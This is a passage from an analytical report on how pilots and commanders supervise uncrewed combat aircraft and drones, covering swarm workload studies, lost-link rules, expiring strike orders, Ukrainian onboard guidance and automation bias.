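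The study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system, had worked on it since 2017, and spent several hours a week using the interface. Adams and colleagues explain that a team member had to command the swarm because of its size, cost and safety risks. The result is good evidence that an expert can do the job, but weak evidence that a newly trained soldier could.

The commander also had help from safety spotters in the field, people who swapped batteries, and the experimenter, who passed on radio messages. People who quote "one person, a hundred robots" to justify a smaller crew can easily forget these staff.

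The true share of overload could be higher or lower than 3.2%, because the researchers had to estimate visual workload and most of the noise data. The headset had no eye tracker, so they used an average visual workload from a model of a different supervision task. An average can't capture the moments when a commander is searching a crowded display for one lost drone. The noise meter also kept failing. Even in the five shifts with some good readings, these made up only 22% of the data, and the researchers replaced the rest with random values from a typical range.

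Because the number of vehicles varied along with the missions, the weather and the length of the shifts, the study can't show how much workload each extra robot added, or at what size a swarm would have become too big. Another OFFSET project, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), aimed to field a system in which one operator commands more than 150 vehicles, but a second large swarm doesn't answer those questions either.

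The biggest difference for a fighter pilot is that overlooking an uncrewed aircraft has worse consequences. If the OFFSET commander overlooked a drone, it usually finished its task and flew back to the launch area by itself. An uncrewed jet with a missile and limited fuel needs closer attention, and the pilot supervising it also has their own aircraft to fly. Published simulator figures for fighter pilots with uncrewed wingmen are hard to find, so a buyer should ask for the programme's own results before accepting a planned number of uncrewed jets per pilot.

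### What pilots have ordered in flight

The public flight tests have involved one or two uncrewed aircraft per fighter.

| Test | Crewed aircraft | Uncrewed aircraft | What the pilot ordered | Means of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Florida | F-16C and F-15E | Two XQ-58As each | Tasks in an air-combat training scenario | Not announced |
| October 2025, Nevada | F-22 | One MQ-20 | Tasks in a mock combat mission | Tablet |
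| February 2026, California | F-22 | One MQ-20 | Manoeuvres, waypoints, a patrol and the engagement of an airborne threat | Commands over a tactical data link |
| May 2026 (announced) | F-35 on the ground | One MQ-20 | Manoeuvres and changes of coordinates | Tablet, through a satellite |
| October 2026 | F-22 | One YFQ-44A | High-level directives for manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks | Probably a tablet |

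The Florida test had the highest ratio of drones to pilots. Hodges, in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, reports that the F-16C and F-15E pilots each controlled two Valkyries, and that the flight reduced pilot workload. The announcement gives no measurement of workload and no baseline for the comparison. Two drones could reduce a pilot's work if the pilot would otherwise have to do their tasks, but would probably add to it if not. Eglin Air Force Base's *Valkyrie test missions advance AF human-machine teaming* describes pilots managing the drones in simulated combat, also without figures. An F-15E carries a second crew member, who could share the work.

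In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 drone, as Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports. The commands went through GRACE, an added computing module that makes it easier to put new software on the F-22, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. A tablet is quick to add to an old cockpit, but it makes the pilot look down and take a hand off the controls, which is one reason to measure interaction time in the air and not only at a desk.

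Army Recognition lists a patrol and an engagement sequence in the February test, and both resemble plays. Combining these plays with waypoints is useful because a pilot can call a patrol and then correct it. How often the pilot needed to make corrections would be a good measure of whether the plays worked, but no count appears to be public.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in a test announced in May 2026, a pilot sitting in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to send orders to an MQ-20 in flight through a satellite in low orbit. The drone sent back its position, height and speed. The test was a useful check of the tablet and of a link that works beyond the horizon, but it provided no evidence on whether a pilot can direct a drone while flying an F-35.

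Tests with simulated and real hardware preceded the October 2026 flight. The Air Force will initially pair its CCAs only with the F-22 (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). It had planned to start fitting F-22s with tablet controls in fiscal year 2026, according to TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, so the pilot probably used a tablet. "High-level directives" could mean plays or a broader aim, and the difference greatly affects workload.

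No figures appear to be public for any of these flights on how long an order took, how long the jet could then work alone, how often it misinterpreted orders, or how well the pilot flew the fighter meanwhile. Most of these would be easy to collect. A tablet can measure interaction time by recording when the pilot opens a menu and when the order goes out. The team could then fly the same mission with zero, one and two drones, and compare the pilot's flying and awareness.

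### Mission orders for a machine

Armies already use mission command, a method that goes back to the Prussian army, to direct people who may have to act while out of contact. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving autonomous systems orders of this kind. The commander would decide what the mission is for, and the machine would decide how to carry it out within stated bounds. This approach would replace meaningful human control, the requirement that a system's use of force respond to human reasons, because the paper argues that this requirement leads to too much direct supervision.

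Critics of direct supervision argue that an opponent can disrupt the link it depends on, and that requiring a person to intervene in every step gives up the machine's advantage in speed. Their case is strong when the machine is searching or choosing routes, but weaker when it is firing a weapon, because the pause for a person's judgement may be the purpose of supervision.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. A wounded soldier needs surgery, but aircraft can't get through, so the commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle. It proposes three routes, and the commander chooses a partly covered one. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, report any unusual risk of detection, and send a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5% to the journey time.

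The vehicle soon raises more dust than expected, so it slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2% to 3%, which is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the available detour adds 7%. The vehicle tries to notify the commander, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when contact returns.

A vehicle that could only follow waypoints might have stopped at the tree with the soldier on board, so the story is a fair example of why a machine needs to be given the aim as well as the route. But mission command relies on subordinates who understand why the commander wants something. A human driver would know that 5% was a rough figure and that the aim was to save a life. The vehicle has only a representation of the aim, such as a set of scores and thresholds, and it will follow these even if they conflict with the commander's purpose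 in a situation nobody foresaw.

Hepworth and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a commander can have confidence in a machine, but mutual trust doesn't apply because the machine can't return it. They rate competence and the acceptance of risk as applicable to machines, and shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and initiative as only partly applicable. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether shared understanding can extend from technical matters to ethical ones.

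For a well-tested task such as the patrol search, it is enough that the machine behaves predictably within the bounds of the commander's intent, even if it doesn't share that intent. But predictability is hardest to establish in unforeseen situations, which are the ones mission command is meant to handle. Human subordinates misunderstand orders too, but their misunderstandings vary from person to person, while every aircraft with the same software may misread an order in the same way.

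The detour shows the weakest part of the proposal. Hepworth and colleagues describe the vehicle as relaxing a constraint to serve the larger intent, but the choice works out because the story is written that way. A machine that may relax any constraint when it can't reach its commander has no firm limits just when nobody can correct it.

An order to a machine should therefore separate firm limits from thresholds that only require a report. In the patrol, the eastern line is a firm limit, and the run-time assurance layer enforces it whether or not the link works. The time B may spend away from its search area could be a reporting threshold, which B may exceed if it tries to call and gets no answer. The order should also specify how to add up deviations, because two delays of 4% each would pass a 5% test if checked separately but fail it if added together.

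An older version of the idea is less vulnerable to the objection. Hepworth and colleagues credit Devitt with introducing the term "meaningful human command" in 2023. Devitt suggested writing bounded actions in advance for a range of scenarios, much as patients write directives about their future medical care. People decide what should happen in each scenario, and the machine has to recognise which one it is in. The machine can still misidentify the scenario, as the dispute between A and B over the contact illustrates, and the directives cover only situations that somebody thought of.

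In the evacuation story, the vehicle repeats its orders back to the commander before it leaves, as a soldier would. This confirms that the message arrived, but it is poor evidence of what the vehicle will do. It would be better to run B's planner through a dozen awkward situations before take-off and show the pilot the resulting plans. If the pilot dislikes one of them, the order needs another priority or limit. A restricted command language can also help. Hepworth and colleagues describe one called JSwarm, which borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language, and maps sentences directly onto a form that machines can process. This should reduce misreadings, but the commander can still forget to state a priority.

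## Keeping the team working when communications fail

When A and B lost their data link, B was away from its search area and the two jets had conflicting assessments of the contact. Nobody could then correct either jet, so their next actions depended on instructions people had loaded before take-off.

A jet usually can't determine why messages have stopped arriving. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a guide for drone pilots, lists interference, faulty equipment, terrain and excessive distance as causes. Jamming may last for hours, while a wing may block an antenna for two seconds during a turn. Someone therefore has to choose how long the jet waits before following its lost-link instructions.

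Suppose the fighter sends a short signal every second and random interference destroys 5% of these signals. If B declares the link lost after three missed signals in a row, it will be wrong about once every 2.3 hours. Waiting for five missed signals cuts this to about once in 39 days of flying, but B then detects a real loss two seconds later. Real interference comes in bursts, so testers need to measure the gaps on actual flights. A link can also fail in one direction, so that B hears the fighter but the fighter doesn't hear B. Both ends can detect a one-way failure if every message confirms the last one received.

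### What to decide before take-off

One possible set of rules for the patrol is:

| Decision | Rule if the link fails |
|---|---|
| Continue | A keeps searching the north. B has five minutes to finish looking at the contact, then goes back to the south. |
| Hold | A jet whose position error grows beyond 500 m moves west, away from the eastern line, and circles. |
| Return | Each jet flies home after 40 minutes of silence, or earlier if fuel is low, by a route and at a height that air traffic controllers know. |
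| Lead | If A and B can reach each other but not the fighter, A assigns the tasks. If they can't, each keeps to its own half. |
| Weapons | Neither jet may take on a new target. An approval that the pilot has already given lapses after 30 seconds. |

Continuing a mission after losing the communications link is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds the added risk. *Optimal Lost-Link Policies for Unmanned Aircraft* (Kim, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to calculate whether it does for an uncrewed aircraft that watches a wildfire alongside crewed aircraft. The method weighs the value of more surveillance against the risk of a malfunction or collision, and allows for the chance that the link comes back.

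In the patrol, B's search is worth 1 point a minute. Suppose a collision would lose 5,000 points. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 per minute, the expected loss is 0.5 points a minute, and B should continue. If a rescue helicopter enters the area and raises the risk to 1 in 2,000, the expected loss is 2.5 points a minute, and B should leave. But flying home gives up the rest of the search, so if the link usually returns within a few minutes, B should first wait somewhere safe.

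People outside the team need to know what the jets will do if they lose contact. The FAA's *UAS Lost Link*, a notice from the US aviation regulator to air traffic controllers, says that a lost-link procedure should include at least a route, places to circle, altitudes, communications procedures and points for ending the flight if recovery is impossible. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* points out that procedures vary by manufacturer and operator, which makes the aircraft harder to predict. The CCA programme could easily have this problem because it has two aircraft makers and several software suppliers. If one jet circles by default and the other goes home, the pilot needs to know which jet will do what.

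A standard can reduce these differences, but writing one takes a lot of work. Unmanned Airspace describes how pilots, controllers, engineers and communications specialists produced DO-400, an aviation standard for lost control links, by working through every phase of flight, from taxiing to landing, and many "what if" cases. In combat, an opponent may also watch for a fixed return route, so commanders may want to vary the route and share it only with people who need to know.

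The rule for passing the lead needs particular care. If any jet that lost contact with the fighter simply took charge, A and B would both do so at the same moment. Each might then assign itself the southern half and leave the north empty. A fixed order of succession prevents this while the two jets can communicate, and fixed areas prevent it when they can't.

The first version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required that if communications fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The policy section of the revision, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), omits that sentence. It says that a system unable to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get more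 input from its operator. In that case, B would have to stop, because it can't get input while the link is down.

Neither text sets a time limit for a target that the pilot selected before the link failed. The commander has to set one.

### When an order goes out of date

Suppose the pilot had also marked a boat moving at 10 m/s (about 19 knots). B last saw it five minutes ago. In that time the boat could have gone 3 km in any direction, so it may be anywhere in a circle with an area of

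$$A=\pi(vt)^2=\pi\times(10\times300)^2\approx 28\text{ million m}^2=28\text{ km}^2$$

An order tied to the boat's old position no longer reliably identifies that boat. The 28 km² circle may contain several other boats, and B could mistake one of them for the boat the pilot marked. If other boats are scattered at random, the chance that the circle contains none of them falls quickly as its area grows.

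| Time since last seen | Area | No other boat, busy water (1 per 10 km²) | No other boat, quiet water (1 per 100 km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.1 km² | 89% | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 4.5 km² | 64% | 96% |
| 5 minutes | 28 km² | 6% | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 113 km² | Almost 0% | 32% |

If a commander wants at least a 95% chance that no other boat is in the circle, the order should expire after about 40 seconds in busy water and just over two minutes in quiet water. With a tenth of the traffic, the order can last only about three times as long, because the circle's area grows with the square of the time. The boat may also speed up, and if it can reach 20 m/s, the five-minute circle covers 113 km².

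Aircraft orders go out of date much faster. At 250 m/s, the disputed contact could be anywhere within 75 km of its last position after five minutes. That area is about 17,700 km², more than twice the size of the search block.

The right expiry time depends on what the order permits. An order to look at the boat is still useful after five minutes, because B can search the circle and at worst waste some fuel. An order to fire at the boat should have expired by then, because B might hit someone else. The clock should start at the last sighting. If the pilot approves a shot based on a four-minute-old report, most of the five minutes have passed before the order is sent.

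If B keeps the boat on camera throughout, the circle doesn't grow. But the pilot may have approved the shot because no fishing boats were nearby, and one can arrive while B is watching the target. An order to fire therefore needs a time limit and a list of conditions that cancel it.

### When the link comes back

Reconnection can cause as much confusion as the failure. Suppose the pilot assumed that B had crashed and sent a message telling A to search the south. The message waits in the radio's queue while B finishes with the contact and goes back south, as its rules require. When the link returns, the message reaches A, and both jets search the south while nobody searches the north.

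When the Falcon 8+, a small drone, reconnects, it immediately stops its lost-link procedure, enters the flight mode selected at the control station and follows the pilot's controls, according to Topcon's manual. This is sensible when the pilot is holding the controls and waiting for the drone. The manual still advises against selecting manual mode during the outage, because the other modes hold the drone's height and make it easier for the pilot to react correctly. An immediate handover would be riskier for a fighter pilot, who may be looking elsewhere when B reconnects.

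A safer sequence for the patrol has four steps:

1. The link has to work for ten seconds or so before anything changes, so that a flickering signal doesn't switch B back and forth.
2. Each aircraft discards queued orders that have expired and reports its position, fuel, current task and last order received.
3. The aircraft compare tracks, using the time and source of each report, and show the pilot any they can't match.
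4. The pilot confirms or changes the tasks. Weapons stay locked until the pilot gives a new approval.

The third step needs the most care. If A and B both carried a copy of the same early radar report, merging their tracks without checking the sources would count that report twice. If one jet's estimate of its own position drifted during the outage, all its tracks will be off by a similar distance, and the software should correct that shift before it treats the two jets' tracks as different objects.

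### Satellites, relays, cable and more autonomy

A team can also try to keep the link working, or to need it less.

| Remedy | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite link | Reaches beyond the horizon | It's still a radio link, and an opponent can jam it |
| Relay | Gets a signal around hills or over the horizon | Losing the relay cuts off everyone who depends on it |
| Fibre-optic cable | Radio jamming can't affect it | The vehicle can go only as far as its cable |
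| More autonomy | Work continues without any link | Nobody can correct a mistake |

A network of many satellites in low orbit makes a team less reliant on line-of-sight radio and older satellites, according to Military Aerospace's *GA-ASI, U.S. Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming*, which covers the test with an F-35 on the ground. Relays help most when they provide alternative routes. If each relay works 90% of the time, a chain of two works 81% of the time, while two separate routes with one relay each provide at least one connection 99% of the time. These figures assume that relays fail independently, but one jammer could block both routes.

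Fibre-optic cable has become common on small drones over Ukraine. StrategyPage's *Winning* reports that 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's use it, but these are one website's rough estimates. Cable suits slow vehicles on short trips. A jet at 200 m/s would use up 20 km of cable in 100 seconds.

Better radios help too. The American manufacturer Skydio sent Ukraine drones that used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming disrupted their communications and reduced their range. Skydio then built a drone that resists jamming and can navigate without satellites.

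Autonomy can reduce reliance on communications but "is not a workaround", according to a view published in Breaking Defense (2022). Uncrewed aircraft that work together still have to communicate with one another, and people eventually need to know what happened. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes a programme based on a similar idea, in which groups of aircraft work under one supervisor, using software that tolerates limited communications capacity and interrupted links.

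The patrol would probably do best with a satellite link as a second route and enough autonomy to continue the search. Weapons approvals would still need an expiry time with both in place.

### Why jamming led to onboard guidance

Most of the field evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 think-tank report based on dozens of interviews, explains why remote control often fails near the end of a flight. Both sides place jammers close to valuable equipment, and hills or buildings can block the signal. Pilots also see the picture two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle hard to hit.

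Onboard guidance deals with all of these problems. A person finds and selects the target while the link works, and the drone's software steers the last stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law whose computer takes over for the last 500 metres. In a test that NPR watched, the pilot selected a moving car and let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. An employee was driving the car along a dirt road, so the test was much easier than combat.

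A drone flying at 25 m/s covers 500 metres in 20 seconds, so the pilot's decision is still recent when it arrives, and the camera has had the target in view since the pilot selected it. This avoids most of the problem of acting on outdated orders. For the same reasons, the evidence has limited relevance to a jet that has been out of contact for twenty minutes and has found something new.

Use of this guidance grew quickly. CSIS reported that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. In June 2025, Stepanenko (2025) was still sceptical in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, and Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* cites a finding by Stepanenko's research institute that neither side was fielding such drones at scale. By July 2026, Trench Art, a newsletter about the war,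 called onboard guidance widespread, dating large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

People still do most of the flying. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that pilots steer the drones by hand until the final approach, and that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. Long-range drones also seem to have moved towards an autonomous final approach. In early 2025, CSIS described the final approach of Ukraine's Lyutyi drone as mainly manual. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described a switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

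### How much the guidance improves results

According to the best-known figures, from CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives a similar success rate with autonomous navigation but a much higher rate without it.

| Claim | Baseline | Where it comes from | Does the source sell the equipment? |
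|---|---|---|---|
| 70–80% of strikes succeed | 10–20% without the guidance | Interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies (CSIS) | Some do |
| About 80% accuracy | 30–50% without AI | Kirichenko | No, but the numbers may come from suppliers |
| 10–15% of missions succeed, or 30–50% with highly skilled pilots | None, as these are the rates for manual flying | Front-line operators (CSIS) | No |

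The first two claims differ mostly because they use different baselines. Kirichenko's 30–50% matches the success rate that operators gave CSIS for highly skilled pilots. Guidance that raises the rate to 70–80% would make an average pilot about five times as successful, but a highly skilled one only about twice as successful. So the guidance may help most by letting ordinary soldiers perform like experts. CSIS reports that training on the autonomous functions takes less than a day, which fits this explanation.

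CSIS also says that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This may be the success-rate claim in another form rather than separate confirmation, since a unit needs an average of about eight drones per success at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

"Success" is also a loose term. The software should bring the drone to a tank or trench, but the drone may not hit the part that would destroy it. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the guidance. Crews may save the guided drones for clear weather or important targets, which could raise or lower the reported rate. It is believable that guidance improves the success rate, because users and sellers both report it and Ukraine keeps buying the equipment, but the 70–80% figure is much less certain.

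A pilot's account in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) supports the basic mechanism. The pilot, called Mex, says a strike 20 km away on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without the guidance. Mex uses the equipment and doesn't sell it, but the account covers only one strike, which Mex chose to describe.

Results can also get worse as the other side adapts. Makarchuk, a developer, told Euromaidan Press that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. Makarchuk gave no baseline and, as a developer, may benefit from demand for something better. Still, a hit rate from March 2025 is weak evidence about late 2026, so a buyer should ask when the supplier measured its hit rate and against which jammers.

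Sellers also make bigger claims. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective", but gave no baseline. Shield AI offered more useful evidence in 2024, when its V-BAT reconnaissance drone flew against seven jammers at a Ukrainian test range. On a later flight, it went 95 km into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian forces then struck with rockets. Shield AI organised the demonstration and its engineers supported the flights, so the flights show what the aircraft can do with expert help but not how often it would succeed.

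### Drone groups and ground robots

In early 2025, CSIS found only small experiments with swarms, and Ukraine had not fielded groups of drones that communicate, make decisions and adjust to one another. The number of AI-guided drones in use has grown a lot since then. Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) reports that one Ukrainian corps was flying so many Hornet drones that they sometimes crossed paths while hunting for supply trucks up to 100 miles from the front. Those drones weren't necessarily working together, and could have been searching the same road twice. Strong public evidence of drones coordinating as a group in combat is still hard to find.

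In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. CSIS notes that people operated all the machines remotely. The attack kept soldiers out of danger, but it depended on working communication links.

Supply and evacuation missions have since become routine. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* gives the defence ministry's count of 203,019 such missions from January to November 2026. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November, more than 1,000 a day. Units record each mission in Ukraine's battle-management system, and specialists from Brave1, a government-backed defence technology group, check the results. The ministry buys robots rather than sells them, but it has an interest in showing progress. The count covers only completed missions, so nobody can use it to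 calculate a success rate or how often robots lost their link and got stuck.

By autumn 2026, robots were also leading attacks. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes an operation called Vivaldi, in which robots entered Russian lines ahead of the infantry. Udinmwen (2026), in *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots*, reports that large drones dropped some of the robots behind those lines. A robot with no soldier beside it can still have an operator, although one headline for that story says that no humans were involved. For *In the Ukraine war, new ground-based drones are playing a key role*, Kakissis (2026) visited people in units that use such robots, who were working from a hut in eastern Ukraine.

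Ukraine's progress on the battlefield isn't a good measure of autonomy either. A speaker in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the recent improvement partly to better use of drones but much more to combining drones, infantry and artillery.

### Wider authority or a reason to stop

The central dispute is what a machine should be allowed to do when it can't reach the person who would normally approve its next action. One argument for giving it more authority is that an opponent could otherwise stop a whole fleet by jamming its communications. Another is that a pilot can usually answer within seconds while the link works, but during an outage the chance to act may pass before anyone can answer.

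Opponents may already be going further. The Ukrainian outlet Frontliner reports in *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* that two Russian drones, the V2U and the Geran-4, find and attack targets on their own. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will end human targeting completely.

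The case for stopping is that a broken link is no evidence about the target. In the earlier example, a contact flagged by only one of the two sensors had a 17% chance of being hostile. That chance stays the same after the link fails, so about five out of six such contacts would be harmless. The sensor data may also be less reliable than it seems, because an opponent who jams the link may also be using decoys or false signals. A rule that gives the jets more freedom to fire when the link fails would also let the opponent decide when they get that freedom, by switching on a jammer.

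US policy doesn't settle the matter. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive updated within 90 days. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the department would limit the risks if the update reduced people's ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

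The rule may also be only a setting that can be changed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A buyer should therefore find out who can change the setting, and test what the aircraft does with its link switched off.

The two sides are closer on most of the mission than they appear. An aircraft that loses contact needs no new permission to fly, search or return home, and stopping it from doing so would waste it. A test pilot writing in War on the Rocks expects that software could one day control such an aircraft from engine start to return, except for selecting targets and using weapons. The Ukrainian evidence supports letting a machine finish an attack if a person selected the target seconds earlier and the machine's camera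 has kept it in view. There is much weaker support for letting a machine choose a new target after a long loss of contact.

A commander who is willing to let the jets choose targets in a particular area should decide that before take-off, state the area and the time, and justify it with reasons that don't depend on the link failing. Letting the jets choose targets would be very hard to justify for the patrol, with civil aircraft nearby and two sensors disagreeing.

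Defending the crewed fighter is the hardest case, because waiting could get the pilot killed. Directive 3000.09 has looser rules for defensive weapons when an operator supervises them and can stop an engagement. If the link is down, the pilot can't stop A from firing, even if A is defending the pilot.

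## Keeping human supervision effective

A rule that lets the pilot stop A or B is useful only if the pilot notices a problem, understands it and acts in time. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of the research needed for military AI, concluded from 30 years of studies that people struggle to monitor complex automation. It predicted that they would continue to struggle even as AI became more capable.

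### Why a supervisor misses a mistake

Sometimes a human supervisor doesn't have enough time to object. Suppose a commander lets a jet carry out an action unless the pilot objects within ten seconds. The pilot needs three seconds to notice the message, four to find the contact on the display, and six to compare the radar and camera reports. The objection comes three seconds late, although the pilot did nothing wrong.

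A pilot can also lose track of the situation. While A and B search by themselves, the pilot has little reason to remember each contact. When one of the jets signals for help, the pilot has to work out the situation again from the display, whereas someone flying the search would already know most of it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should raise doubt. It leads to two kinds of error. The pilot may follow wrong advice, for example by accepting jet B's incorrect labeling of the contact as civil without checking jet A's radar report. The pilot may also fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example by not looking for a second contact that neither jet reported.

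False alarms, by contrast, lead people to trust a system too little. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of B's decisions contains a serious mistake, and a warning system catches all of these but also goes off for 1% of sound decisions. The pilot gets about ten false warnings for each true one and will probably start to ignore them. Too little trust can be as deadly as too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

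Skills also fade without practice. A pilot who used to identify ten contacts on every flight but now checks one a month will probably be slower and less accurate when B hands over a difficult one.

Better software can make some of these problems worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This weakens a common argument for human approval, which assumes that the pilot's errors are independent of B's. Under that assumption, if B is wrong 5% of the time and a pilot working alone is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong together only 0.5% of the time. If the pilot instead accepts 60% of B's wrong recommendations, 3% of decisions end up wrong, which is six times as many. An approval that only repeats B's recommendation adds no independent check.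 The National Academies therefore warn against treating people as independent judges of what an AI recommends.

### Matching trust to reliability

Trust calibration means bringing a person's trust in a machine into line with how reliable it is. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a set of slides on autonomy for dogfights, uses a definition with three probabilities: the machine's chance of doing a task correctly, the pilot's own chance, and the pilot's estimate of the machine's chance. A pilot overtrusts the machine when

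$$P_{\text{estimate}}>P_{\text{pilot}}>P_{\text{machine}}$$

and undertrusts it when both signs point the other way.

Suppose B identifies small boats correctly 70% of the time and the pilot, looking at the same pictures, gets 80% right. A pilot who thinks B gets 90% right will leave the job to B and lose ten percentage points of accuracy. In haze, B's infrared camera might do better than the pilot's eyes, and the pilot should then rely on B. Trust therefore has to vary with the task and the conditions, and a single score for "trust in the drone" doesn't show that variation.

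The definition leaves out workload. A pilot who is slightly better than B at identifying boats may still be right to let B do it while the pilot is flying through mountains.

### When the machine keeps changing

Pilots learn what to expect from an uncrewed jet mainly by watching it, which is harder when the jet adapts. It might investigate one contact and ignore a similar one ten minutes later because it has less fuel. Its rules haven't changed, but the pilot may see only that it behaved differently.

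Software updates cause a bigger problem because they make a pilot's past experience with B less relevant. A pilot who has watched B identify 100 contacts without a mistake can be 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions is below about 3%. If a company updates the software every week and the pilot sees 20 identifications between updates, then after a week without mistakes the pilot can be equally confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. Experience with older versions is still some evidence. With the overnight updates that the Air Force wants, pilots would have to rely on testers for most of their knowledge of the current version.

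Supervisors also have to decide whether a surprise is a fault. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes flight-testing collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) as a change from being a pilot to something like a dog handler. A test pilot's instinct is to stop when a machine does something unexpected, but with these aircraft the unexpected action might be a good one. Pilots who stop every surprise lose much of the benefit of autonomy, but those who get used to surprises may let a dangerous one continue.

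Operators' first impressions of a system may also continue to shape their trust after its accuracy changes. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience used an F-16 simulator with four simulated CCAs. In each of four missions, they judged whether each of five air-defence targets was real or a decoy, using a confidence score that combined data from the drones' sensors. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission. Trust averaged 3.8 in missions where the score was accurate throughout or at first, and 2.4 where it was wrong throughout or at first. When accuracy changed partway through, trust did not change significantly.

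If that is right, a pilot could keep trusting B after its camera ices over. But the paper contradicts itself about two of the four missions. In the text, one began with good advice and the other had bad advice throughout, but a table roughly reverses them. If the table is correct, participants trusted the system in a mission where all its advice was bad, and the explanation about first impressions fails. CAE, a company that sells simulators and training, funded the work. The finding is worth testing again, but it is not yet strong enough to base a cockpit design on.

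Experienced pilots seem able to judge each drone's reliability separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports an Air Force experiment by Joseph Lyons and others in which 13 fighter pilots monitored four simulated CCAs through six scenarios. One drone made errors in four of the scenarios. Earlier laboratory studies had found that one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in the others, but this experiment found no significant effect on trust in the other drones. That is encouraging for a fleet that uses several companies' software. With 13 pilots, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Lyons called for others to repeat it. The faulty drone did increase the pilots' workload, so a pilot may judge the other three correctly and still have less time to monitor them.

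### How often people accept wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which the researchers made right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

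People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was as likely to be right as wrong. But this suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people rely on it more, so a one-hour introduction could do more harm than good. Skill at the task also mattered, as people who got every practice round wrong later followed AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

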